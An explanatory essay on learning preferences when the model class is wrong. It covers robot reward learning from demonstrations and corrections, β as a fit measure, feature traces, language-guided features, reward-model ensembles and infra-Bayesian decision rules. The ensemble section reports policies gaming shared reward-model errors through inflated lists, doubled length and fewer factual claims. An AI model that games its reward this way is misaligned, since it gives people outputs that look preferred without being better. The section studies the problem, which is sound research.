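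In the experiments, the arm carried a coffee cup from a shelf to a table. The robot's features were efficiency, distance from the table and closeness to a laptop. It considered 19 weight vectors and nine values of β from 0.01 to 100. It used 1,500 sample movements to represent all the alternatives. It began with equal probabilities and applied Bayes' rule to each demonstration.

If some weights explain a demonstration well, the posterior concentrates on those weights and a high β. If none do, the most probable β is low for every weight vector, which suggests that a feature is missing. The robot can then stop and ask for clarification, or ignore the demonstration. Even if it updates on the demonstration, it learns little. At β = 0, every weight vector predicts completely random movement, so the posterior on the weights equals the prior.

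Twelve people gave demonstrations. When they tried to avoid the laptop, ten of the twelve demonstrations led to a high β on the correct weights. When they tried to keep the cup away from their own bodies, a distance that none of the robot's features measured, the posterior spread over all the weight vectors at the lowest values of β.

The method failed when the demonstrations began from a different position and people were trying to protect their bodies. Some of their movements also happened to stay clear of the laptop, and the robot inferred with high confidence that they wanted to avoid the laptop. This is the same error as the delivery company's, where speed took the place of safety. Other people took the shortest route that avoided their bodies, which passed close to the laptop, and the robot assigned these demonstrations a low β. Taken together, the 12 demonstrations still led the robot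 to favour avoiding the laptop, though with less confidence than when people had intended to avoid it.

A demonstration can also look unexplained even when the robot has the right feature. Bobu and colleagues asked people to keep the cup close to the table, and most lowered it gradually. The robot's cost function added up the cup's distance from the table along the whole path, so the best movement was to drop to the table at once. A single demonstration therefore looked noisy, but the robot learned the correct weights from all 12 together.

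### What β can miss

The sugar example shows how β differs from a goodness-of-fit test. The two hypotheses are that each spoonful adds 1 or subtracts 1. When the two pairs of cups are equally common, the best β is 0.30 for the first and 0 for the second. Customers who gained 1 from each spoonful and followed the Bradley-Terry rule would produce a β near 1, so a threshold of 0.5 would detect the problem.

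But if 90% of the comparisons are between zero and one spoonful, β for the first hypothesis rises to 1.51. The robot would then be confident in a model that is still wrong about every comparison between one spoonful and two. The chi-squared statistic for 1,000 such comparisons is about 228, so a goodness-of-fit test would easily detect the error.

β can also be low when the class is adequate. A customer who likes sugar but chooses carelessly has a low β too, although a straight line describes her tastes correctly. A chi-squared test wouldn't reject the line in her case. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't tell a missing hypothesis from a wrong choice model.

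### Learning less from pushes the robot can't explain

A robot has to respond to a push almost immediately, so Bobu and colleagues developed a faster method for corrections. It assumes that people don't waste effort. The robot first works out how the push would change its planned path, and what features the changed path would have. It then calculates the gentlest push that would have produced the same features. The estimate of β is

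β = k / (2 × (squared size of the actual push − squared size of the gentlest push))

where k is the number of dimensions in which a person can push, such as one for each of the arm's seven joints.

Suppose that only the downward part of a push affects the cup's distance from the table. A woman pushes 3 units down and 1 unit sideways, so the squared size of her push is 9 + 1 = 10. Pushing 3 units straight down would have had the same effect on the distance, with a squared size of 9. With k = 7, the estimate is 7/(2 × (10 − 9)) = 3.5. If she instead pushes 1 unit down and 3 sideways, the smallest push with the same effect has a squared size of 1. The estimate falls to 7/(2 × (10 − 1)), or about 0.39, so she probably wasn't trying to lower the cup.

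The robot converts β into a probability that its features can explain the push. For this, Bobu and colleagues used recorded pushes from people whose intentions they knew. The robot then updates its weights:

new weights = old weights − α × g × (features of the corrected path − features of the planned path)

α sets the size of the step, and g is a number between 0 and 1:

g = A / (A + B)

A = P(explainable, given β) × P(corrected features, if explainable)

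B = P(not explainable, given β) × P(corrected features, if not explainable)

Earlier methods assumed that the robot could explain every push, which makes g equal to 1. When the robot is sure that it can't explain a push, g is 0 and the weights don't change. A depends on the new weights, so the robot has to solve the equation numerically.

Bobu and colleagues recorded pushes from 12 people, who tried to correct the cup's distance from the table, its distance from themselves or its angle. They then calculated what β would have been if the robot had known about only some of these features. β was significantly higher for corrections the robot could represent (F(1,521) = 9.9, p = 0.0017). Even the pushes it couldn't represent noticeably changed the features it knew about, so a robot that learned from every push would have learned things nobody intended.

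In a further study, 12 people corrected a robot while it was learning. It carried the cup too high in two tasks and at the wrong angle in the other two, and it could represent the relevant feature in only one task of each kind. Bobu and colleagues measured regret as the difference in features between the robot's path and the intended one. Regret was significantly lower with the new method than with the ordinary update when the robot couldn't represent the correction (p = 0.001), but did not differ significantly when it could (p = 0.9991). In a survey, participants also reported less unintended learning with the new method (p = 0.0046), but their ratings of how well the robot completed the task and understood what they wanted did not differ significantly.

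These results support the method for a robot with a few features and a person who corrects one thing at a time. When the relevant feature was missing, the robot still didn't learn to do what people were asking and only avoided spoiling the rest of its behaviour. The method also depends on calibration data, which required people to correct a feature that the researchers had chosen.

### Why larger classes are harder to check

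A richer class can explain more kinds of behaviour, but sometimes wrongly. Bobu and colleagues call this a fundamental problem with detecting misspecification. An expressive class will usually contain a hypothesis that explains any one demonstration, so only a large and varied set of demonstrations can show that no hypothesis explains them all. Milli and colleagues' test for missing features fails for the same reason when a robot has many features.

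For paired comparisons, it is possible to count how much evidence remains for a check. Each free parameter uses up one observed rate of choice, so

number of checks = number of distinct pairs compared − number of free parameters

The straight line for sugar has one parameter, so fitting it to the two pairs in the data leaves one pair to check the fit. The quadratic has two parameters, which leaves no check, so it would fit both pairs perfectly even if people didn't follow the Bradley-Terry rule.

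If K drinks each get their own score, only differences between scores matter, so there are K − 1 free parameters. Comparing all K(K − 1)/2 pairs leaves (K − 1)(K − 2)/2 checks on the model. With three drinks, the only check is whether the odds of choosing tea over water equal the product of the other two odds. With ten drinks, there are 36 checks. The model wrongly ranked coffee above tea for a crowd that had made only three kinds of comparison among four drinks, which left no checks.

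A neural reward model can have far more parameters than there are comparisons, and people usually compare each pair of answers only once. Developers can still test the model on comparisons left out of training, but they need to know how accurate a perfect model would be, because no model can predict every choice if people disagree.

Asking two people to judge each pair gives an estimate of this limit. If a share p of people choose the more popular answer in a pair, two people agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², and the best possible model is right with probability p. Suppose two people agree 68% of the time on average. If people split in the same proportion on every pair, p is always 0.8 and the best possible model would be right 80% of the time. If instead everyone agrees on 36% of the pairs and people split evenly on the rest, the best possible model would be right only 68% of the time.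 A reward model with 68% accuracy could therefore be at the limit or 12 percentage points below it. Collecting more judgements of each pair would narrow the range.

### Ensembles that agree on the same mistake

An ensemble is a group of models trained for the same purpose. Developers often treat disagreement within an ensemble as a sign that a prediction is unreliable. This helps with errors that differ between the models, but not with errors they share. If the individual errors are independent, averaging n models gives

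average squared error = (shared error)² + (variance between models) / n

Five straight lines, each fitted to a new set of 1,000 sugar comparisons, would mostly have slopes between 0.2 and 0.4. All five would predict that two spoonfuls is best, but they would agree only because of the amount of data.

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested ensembles of neural reward models. They trained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, using the same method but different random seeds, so each model also saw a different sample of text. They then made five reward models from each language model. At the largest size, the 25 reward models predicted human choices between summaries of Reddit posts with an average accuracy of 71.4% and a standard deviation of only 0.8 points.

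Yet when two of these reward models were built on different language models and each picked the best of 16 answers, they disagreed more than half the time. Two built on the same language model agreed more often, so sharing a language model made their errors more alike.

Ensembles did improve the results. A larger reward model compared summaries chosen by best-of-n selection with those of the starting policy. The chosen summaries won 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with an ensemble built on one language model, and 90% with an ensemble built on five. The larger model was trained on the same human data as the ensembles, so it may have shared some of their errors. A separate language model that wasn't trained on these data also rated the ensembles' results higher, but its ratings showed more over-optimisation when Eisenstein and colleagues used reinforcement learning.

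Even the more varied ensembles shared large errors. About 8% of the answers in the human comparisons for a helpful assistant contained lists, with similar shares among preferred and rejected answers. After reinforcement learning against an ensemble, about 50% of the assistant's answers contained lists. The Reddit summaries doubled in length and copied longer stretches of the original posts. A policy trained for factual accuracy wrote shorter news summaries with fewer numbers, presumably because a summary with fewer claims has fewer chances to be wrong. In each case the ensemble's members had the same tendency, so averaging them couldn't remove it.

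Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensembles of reward models tend to measure uncertainty well for borderline cases similar to the training data, but underestimate it for unfamiliar cases. Optimisation moves the policy towards unfamiliar answers, where all the models may extrapolate in the same wrong way. Eisenstein and colleagues recommend methods whose uncertainty depends explicitly on how far an answer is from the training data.

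More recent work has reduced the computing resources that ensembles need. *UMM-RM* (2025) reviews designs in which reward models share most of a network, or in which developers average the parameters of several models into one. It also cites evidence that small trainable add-ons spread through the network resist reward hacking better than separate scoring units on top of it. These designs save resources by sharing parts, but in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments, reward models that shared a pretrained model made more similar errors. Agreement within such an ensemble may therefore be particularly poor evidence that a reward is correct.

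### Teaching the robot a new feature

A robot that notices it can't explain a correction can ask for help. *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2020) lets people teach the robot a missing feature directly. When the estimated β falls below a threshold, the robot asks for "feature traces". To teach it about distance from a laptop, a person places the arm above the laptop and moves it steadily away, then repeats this in other directions.

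The feature should fall along each trace, so every pair of positions in a trace gives a comparison. The robot trains a small neural network on these comparisons by the Bradley-Terry rule, with the feature's value in place of utility. A trace of 39 positions, the average length in the experiments, provides 741 pairs, although they are far from independent. The robot also assumes that all traces start at about the same high value and end at about the same low one. It then adds the new feature to its objective with a weight of zero and uses the push it couldn't explain to work out the right weight.

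Bobu and colleagues compared this method with a neural network that learned a reward from full demonstrations. The network received the known features and 27 numbers describing positions. It could in principle construct the missing feature itself, and its demonstrations contained more data points than the traces. In three tasks, the researchers measured how close each learned reward was to the true one at 10,000 positions, many of them far from the training data. The rewards learned from traces were closer at every amount of data tested, up to ten traces or demonstrations. They also improved with more data, whereas the network's rewards showed no consistent improvement.

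Twelve people then taught features in a simulator. Their features were slightly worse than an expert's but still led to better rewards than those the flexible network learned from an expert's demonstrations on a real robot. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022) extended the approach to robots that learn before they are used, and again found that learning features first required less data.

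This is good evidence that asking about one feature at a time saves data, but the conditions were favourable. All participants had technical backgrounds, and the researchers told them which feature to teach. Someone who feels uncomfortable near a robot may not know what is bothering her, or how to demonstrate more and less of it. Even simple features caused trouble when the network received positions and orientations together, because it picked up accidental correlations between them, so the researchers had to give it one or the other.

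### Asking in words

Language can identify a feature more directly than movement can. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) presents FLEX, a system in which a language model edits the robot's list of features. If someone says "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!", FLEX first checks whether the current features cover the complaint. If they don't, the language model names a new feature and writes the code to compute it. FLEX can then generalise the feature, for example from laptops to all electronic devices, and remove features that seem irrelevant. The robot learns the features' weights separately, from demonstrations.

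FLEX has no equivalent of β. It relies on the person to notice that the robot is behaving wrongly, and on the language model to judge whether a feature is missing.

The FLEX researchers tested it on grid worlds with known rewards. In the table, 1 is the best possible result and 0 the worst.

| Method | A feature is missing | A feature is too narrow | One missing, one irrelevant | All three problems |
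|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only adds features | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| Starts with a long list and removes features | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.43 | 0.83 |
| Asks a language model for a new list in one step | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.99 | 0.78 |
| FLEX | 1.00 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.99 |

Each scenario called for a particular combination of FLEX's own operations, so a high score isn't surprising. In a more informative test, a simulated robot arm received a series of five corrections, with the objects changing in between. FLEX kept performing well, but the other methods got worse as irrelevant features accumulated. In a user study, 12 participants rated FLEX better at performing the task, understanding their intentions and avoiding unintended consequences than the method that only adds features.

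These tests used preferences that most people would recognise, such as keeping coffee away from electronics. The FLEX paper acknowledges that the approach fails for personal or counterintuitive preferences. This is a serious limitation, because a designer could have anticipated many of the common ones. FLEX also ignores what a correction implies about the size of a weight, so from "stay even further away" it learns only that distance matters.

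Other recent work deals with features that the robot already has. *Masked IRL* (2025) uses a language model to identify which of the robot's inputs matter for an instruction, so that the reward doesn't depend on the rest. Giving the reward network the instruction wasn't enough, because the network easily learned accidental correlations. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) looks for features that vary widely between demonstrations. If someone carries a cup at nearly the same height every time, she probably cares about the height. If its distance from a laptop varies a lot, either she doesn't care about the distance or she found it hard to control. The robot explains this uncertainty in words and asks for demonstrations that would resolve it. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) uses the same signal to choose which comparisons to ask people about.

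These methods make better use of a person's time, but a robot can't measure the variation of a feature that isn't on its list. *Asking Smarter Questions* assumes a suitable list of candidate features already exists. A robot could use poor absolute fit to decide when to enlarge the list, and variation to decide which listed features to ask about.

### What a larger class costs

Adding features or using a more flexible network reduces misspecification but makes the estimates less precise. Suppose people's true utilities for zero, one and two spoonfuls of sugar are 0, 0.3 and 0.6, so a straight line is correct. After 100 comparisons, divided equally between the two adjacent pairs, a learner restricted to lines recommends two spoonfuls about 93% of the time. A learner that can also fit quadratics does so only about 83% of the time, because it sometimes mistakes chance variation for a peak at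 one spoonful. If the true utilities are instead 0, 2 and 1, the quadratic learner almost always recommends the correct amount, one spoonful, after the same number of comparisons, while the linear learner never does.

A larger class can also make the answer impossible to determine, however much data the learner has. When every comparison was between zero and one spoonful, the learner with lines confidently and wrongly recommended two. A learner with quadratics finds infinitely many curves that give one spoonful a utility of 2, and these curves differ on whether a second spoonful is good or bad. The larger class is an improvement if the learner keeps track of all the curves and asks someone to try two spoonfuls. If its software returns just one of the curves, the recommendation may be no better than before.

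The flexible network in the feature-trace experiments had the same difficulty. Many reward functions can explain the same demonstrations yet differ greatly in states the demonstrations never reach. Feature traces reduce this ambiguity by covering states that no good demonstration would visit, such as positions directly above the laptop.

Enlarging the choice model at the same time makes the problem worse, and Armstrong and Mindermann's result is the extreme case. It therefore seems best to enlarge the class when a check of absolute fit fails, choose the new features with a person's help, and collect data in which the new features vary independently of the old ones.

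### Decision rules for a truth outside the class

Repairs such as giving the data less weight, adding AuxDPO's offsets and limiting optimisation keep the original class and change how the learner uses it. A more radical approach lets a hypothesis be a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. Such a hypothesis can specify some features of the real distribution and leave others open, and it is true if the real distribution is anywhere in the set.

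A learner with such a hypothesis can't calculate a single expected utility for each option. A common rule is to choose the option with the best worst case:

best option = the a that maximises (the minimum over distributions P in the set of the expected utility of a under P)

The economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave this rule a formal foundation in 1989. If the truth is in the set, the option the rule chooses is worth at least its calculated worst case.

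Suppose the tea assistant believes only that the first spoonful of sugar adds between 1 and 3 units of utility, and that the second changes utility by between −1.5 and +2. The true values are +2 and −1. No sugar is worth 0, one spoonful is worth at least 1, and two could be worth as little as −0.5. The assistant serves one spoonful, which is correct, although it doesn't know the shape of the utility curve. Data can still refute its hypothesis. Under the Bradley-Terry rule, people should take the first spoonful between 73% and 95% of the time, and a lower rate over many choices would show that the hypothesis is wrong.

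The rule can be too cautious. If the second spoonful were worth +2, the assistant would give up that gain every time. Another rule, minimax regret, picks the option whose greatest possible shortfall from the best choice is smallest. One spoonful could fall short by 2 and two spoonfuls by 1.5, so an assistant that had to pick a single amount by this rule would serve two. Both rules use the same set, but only one gives the right answer here, and which one does depends on the true values.

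#### Infra-Bayesianism

In 2020, the AI alignment researchers Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel began publishing infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning and decision-making that uses sets of distributions and the worst-case rule. Their motivation is that the world is far more complicated than any learner inside it, so a realistic learner can't have a hypothesis that describes everything, though it might still have a correct hypothesis about some regularities.

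The theory has to solve a problem with learning over time. Suppose an urn contains one red ball and two others, each of which may be black or yellow. A player will draw one ball, and she wins if it is yellow or if it matches her bet on red or black. Planning to bet on black gives her a two-thirds chance of winning, whatever the mix. Planning to bet on red might give her only a one-third chance, so the worst-case rule favours black.

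Now she learns that the ball isn't yellow. If she updates each distribution in the ordinary way, the chance of black could be as low as 0, while the chance of red is at least one third. Under the worst-case rule she then prefers red, so she abandons her plan.

Infra-Bayesian updating prevents this by recording, for each distribution in the set, the utility the player would have received had events turned out differently. The distribution with two yellow balls is bad for a bet on black, but it gave her a two-thirds chance of winning with a yellow ball. When she counts that chance, betting on black is again worth two thirds under every distribution. Kosoy and Appel proved that their rule is dynamically consistent in general, meaning the plan that was best at the start remains best after each observation.

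In 2024, Kosoy studied a learner that learns by trial, repeatedly choosing among options. Each option has an unknown set of possible distributions, and an adversary picks one from the set each time. For certain classes with a linear structure, she gave an algorithm and proved a bound on its regret. In 2025, Appel and Kosoy extended the theory to a much wider range of decision problems, including reinforcement learning with a finite number of states.

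In these results, regret is the shortfall from the best payoff that the true hypothesis guarantees. That guaranteed payoff can be much less than the best payoff actually available, because the adversary assumed in the proof may be harsher than the real world. The 2025 results also do not address how much computation the learner would need.

The theorems still require a good hypothesis class, because the real process must lie within one of the learner's sets. This is a weaker condition than having an exact description of the process. Choosing the sets involves the same kind of trade-off as choosing features, since a narrow set may exclude the truth and a wide one may guarantee very little. The tea assistant's set was useful because it ruled out the possibility that the first spoonful does harm.

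The theory also usually takes the utility function as given and applies the sets to the learner's beliefs about the world, but a preference learner is uncertain about the utility function itself. The tea example treats a customer's utilities as unknown facts about the world, but the assistant still needs a choice model to learn about them from her orders.
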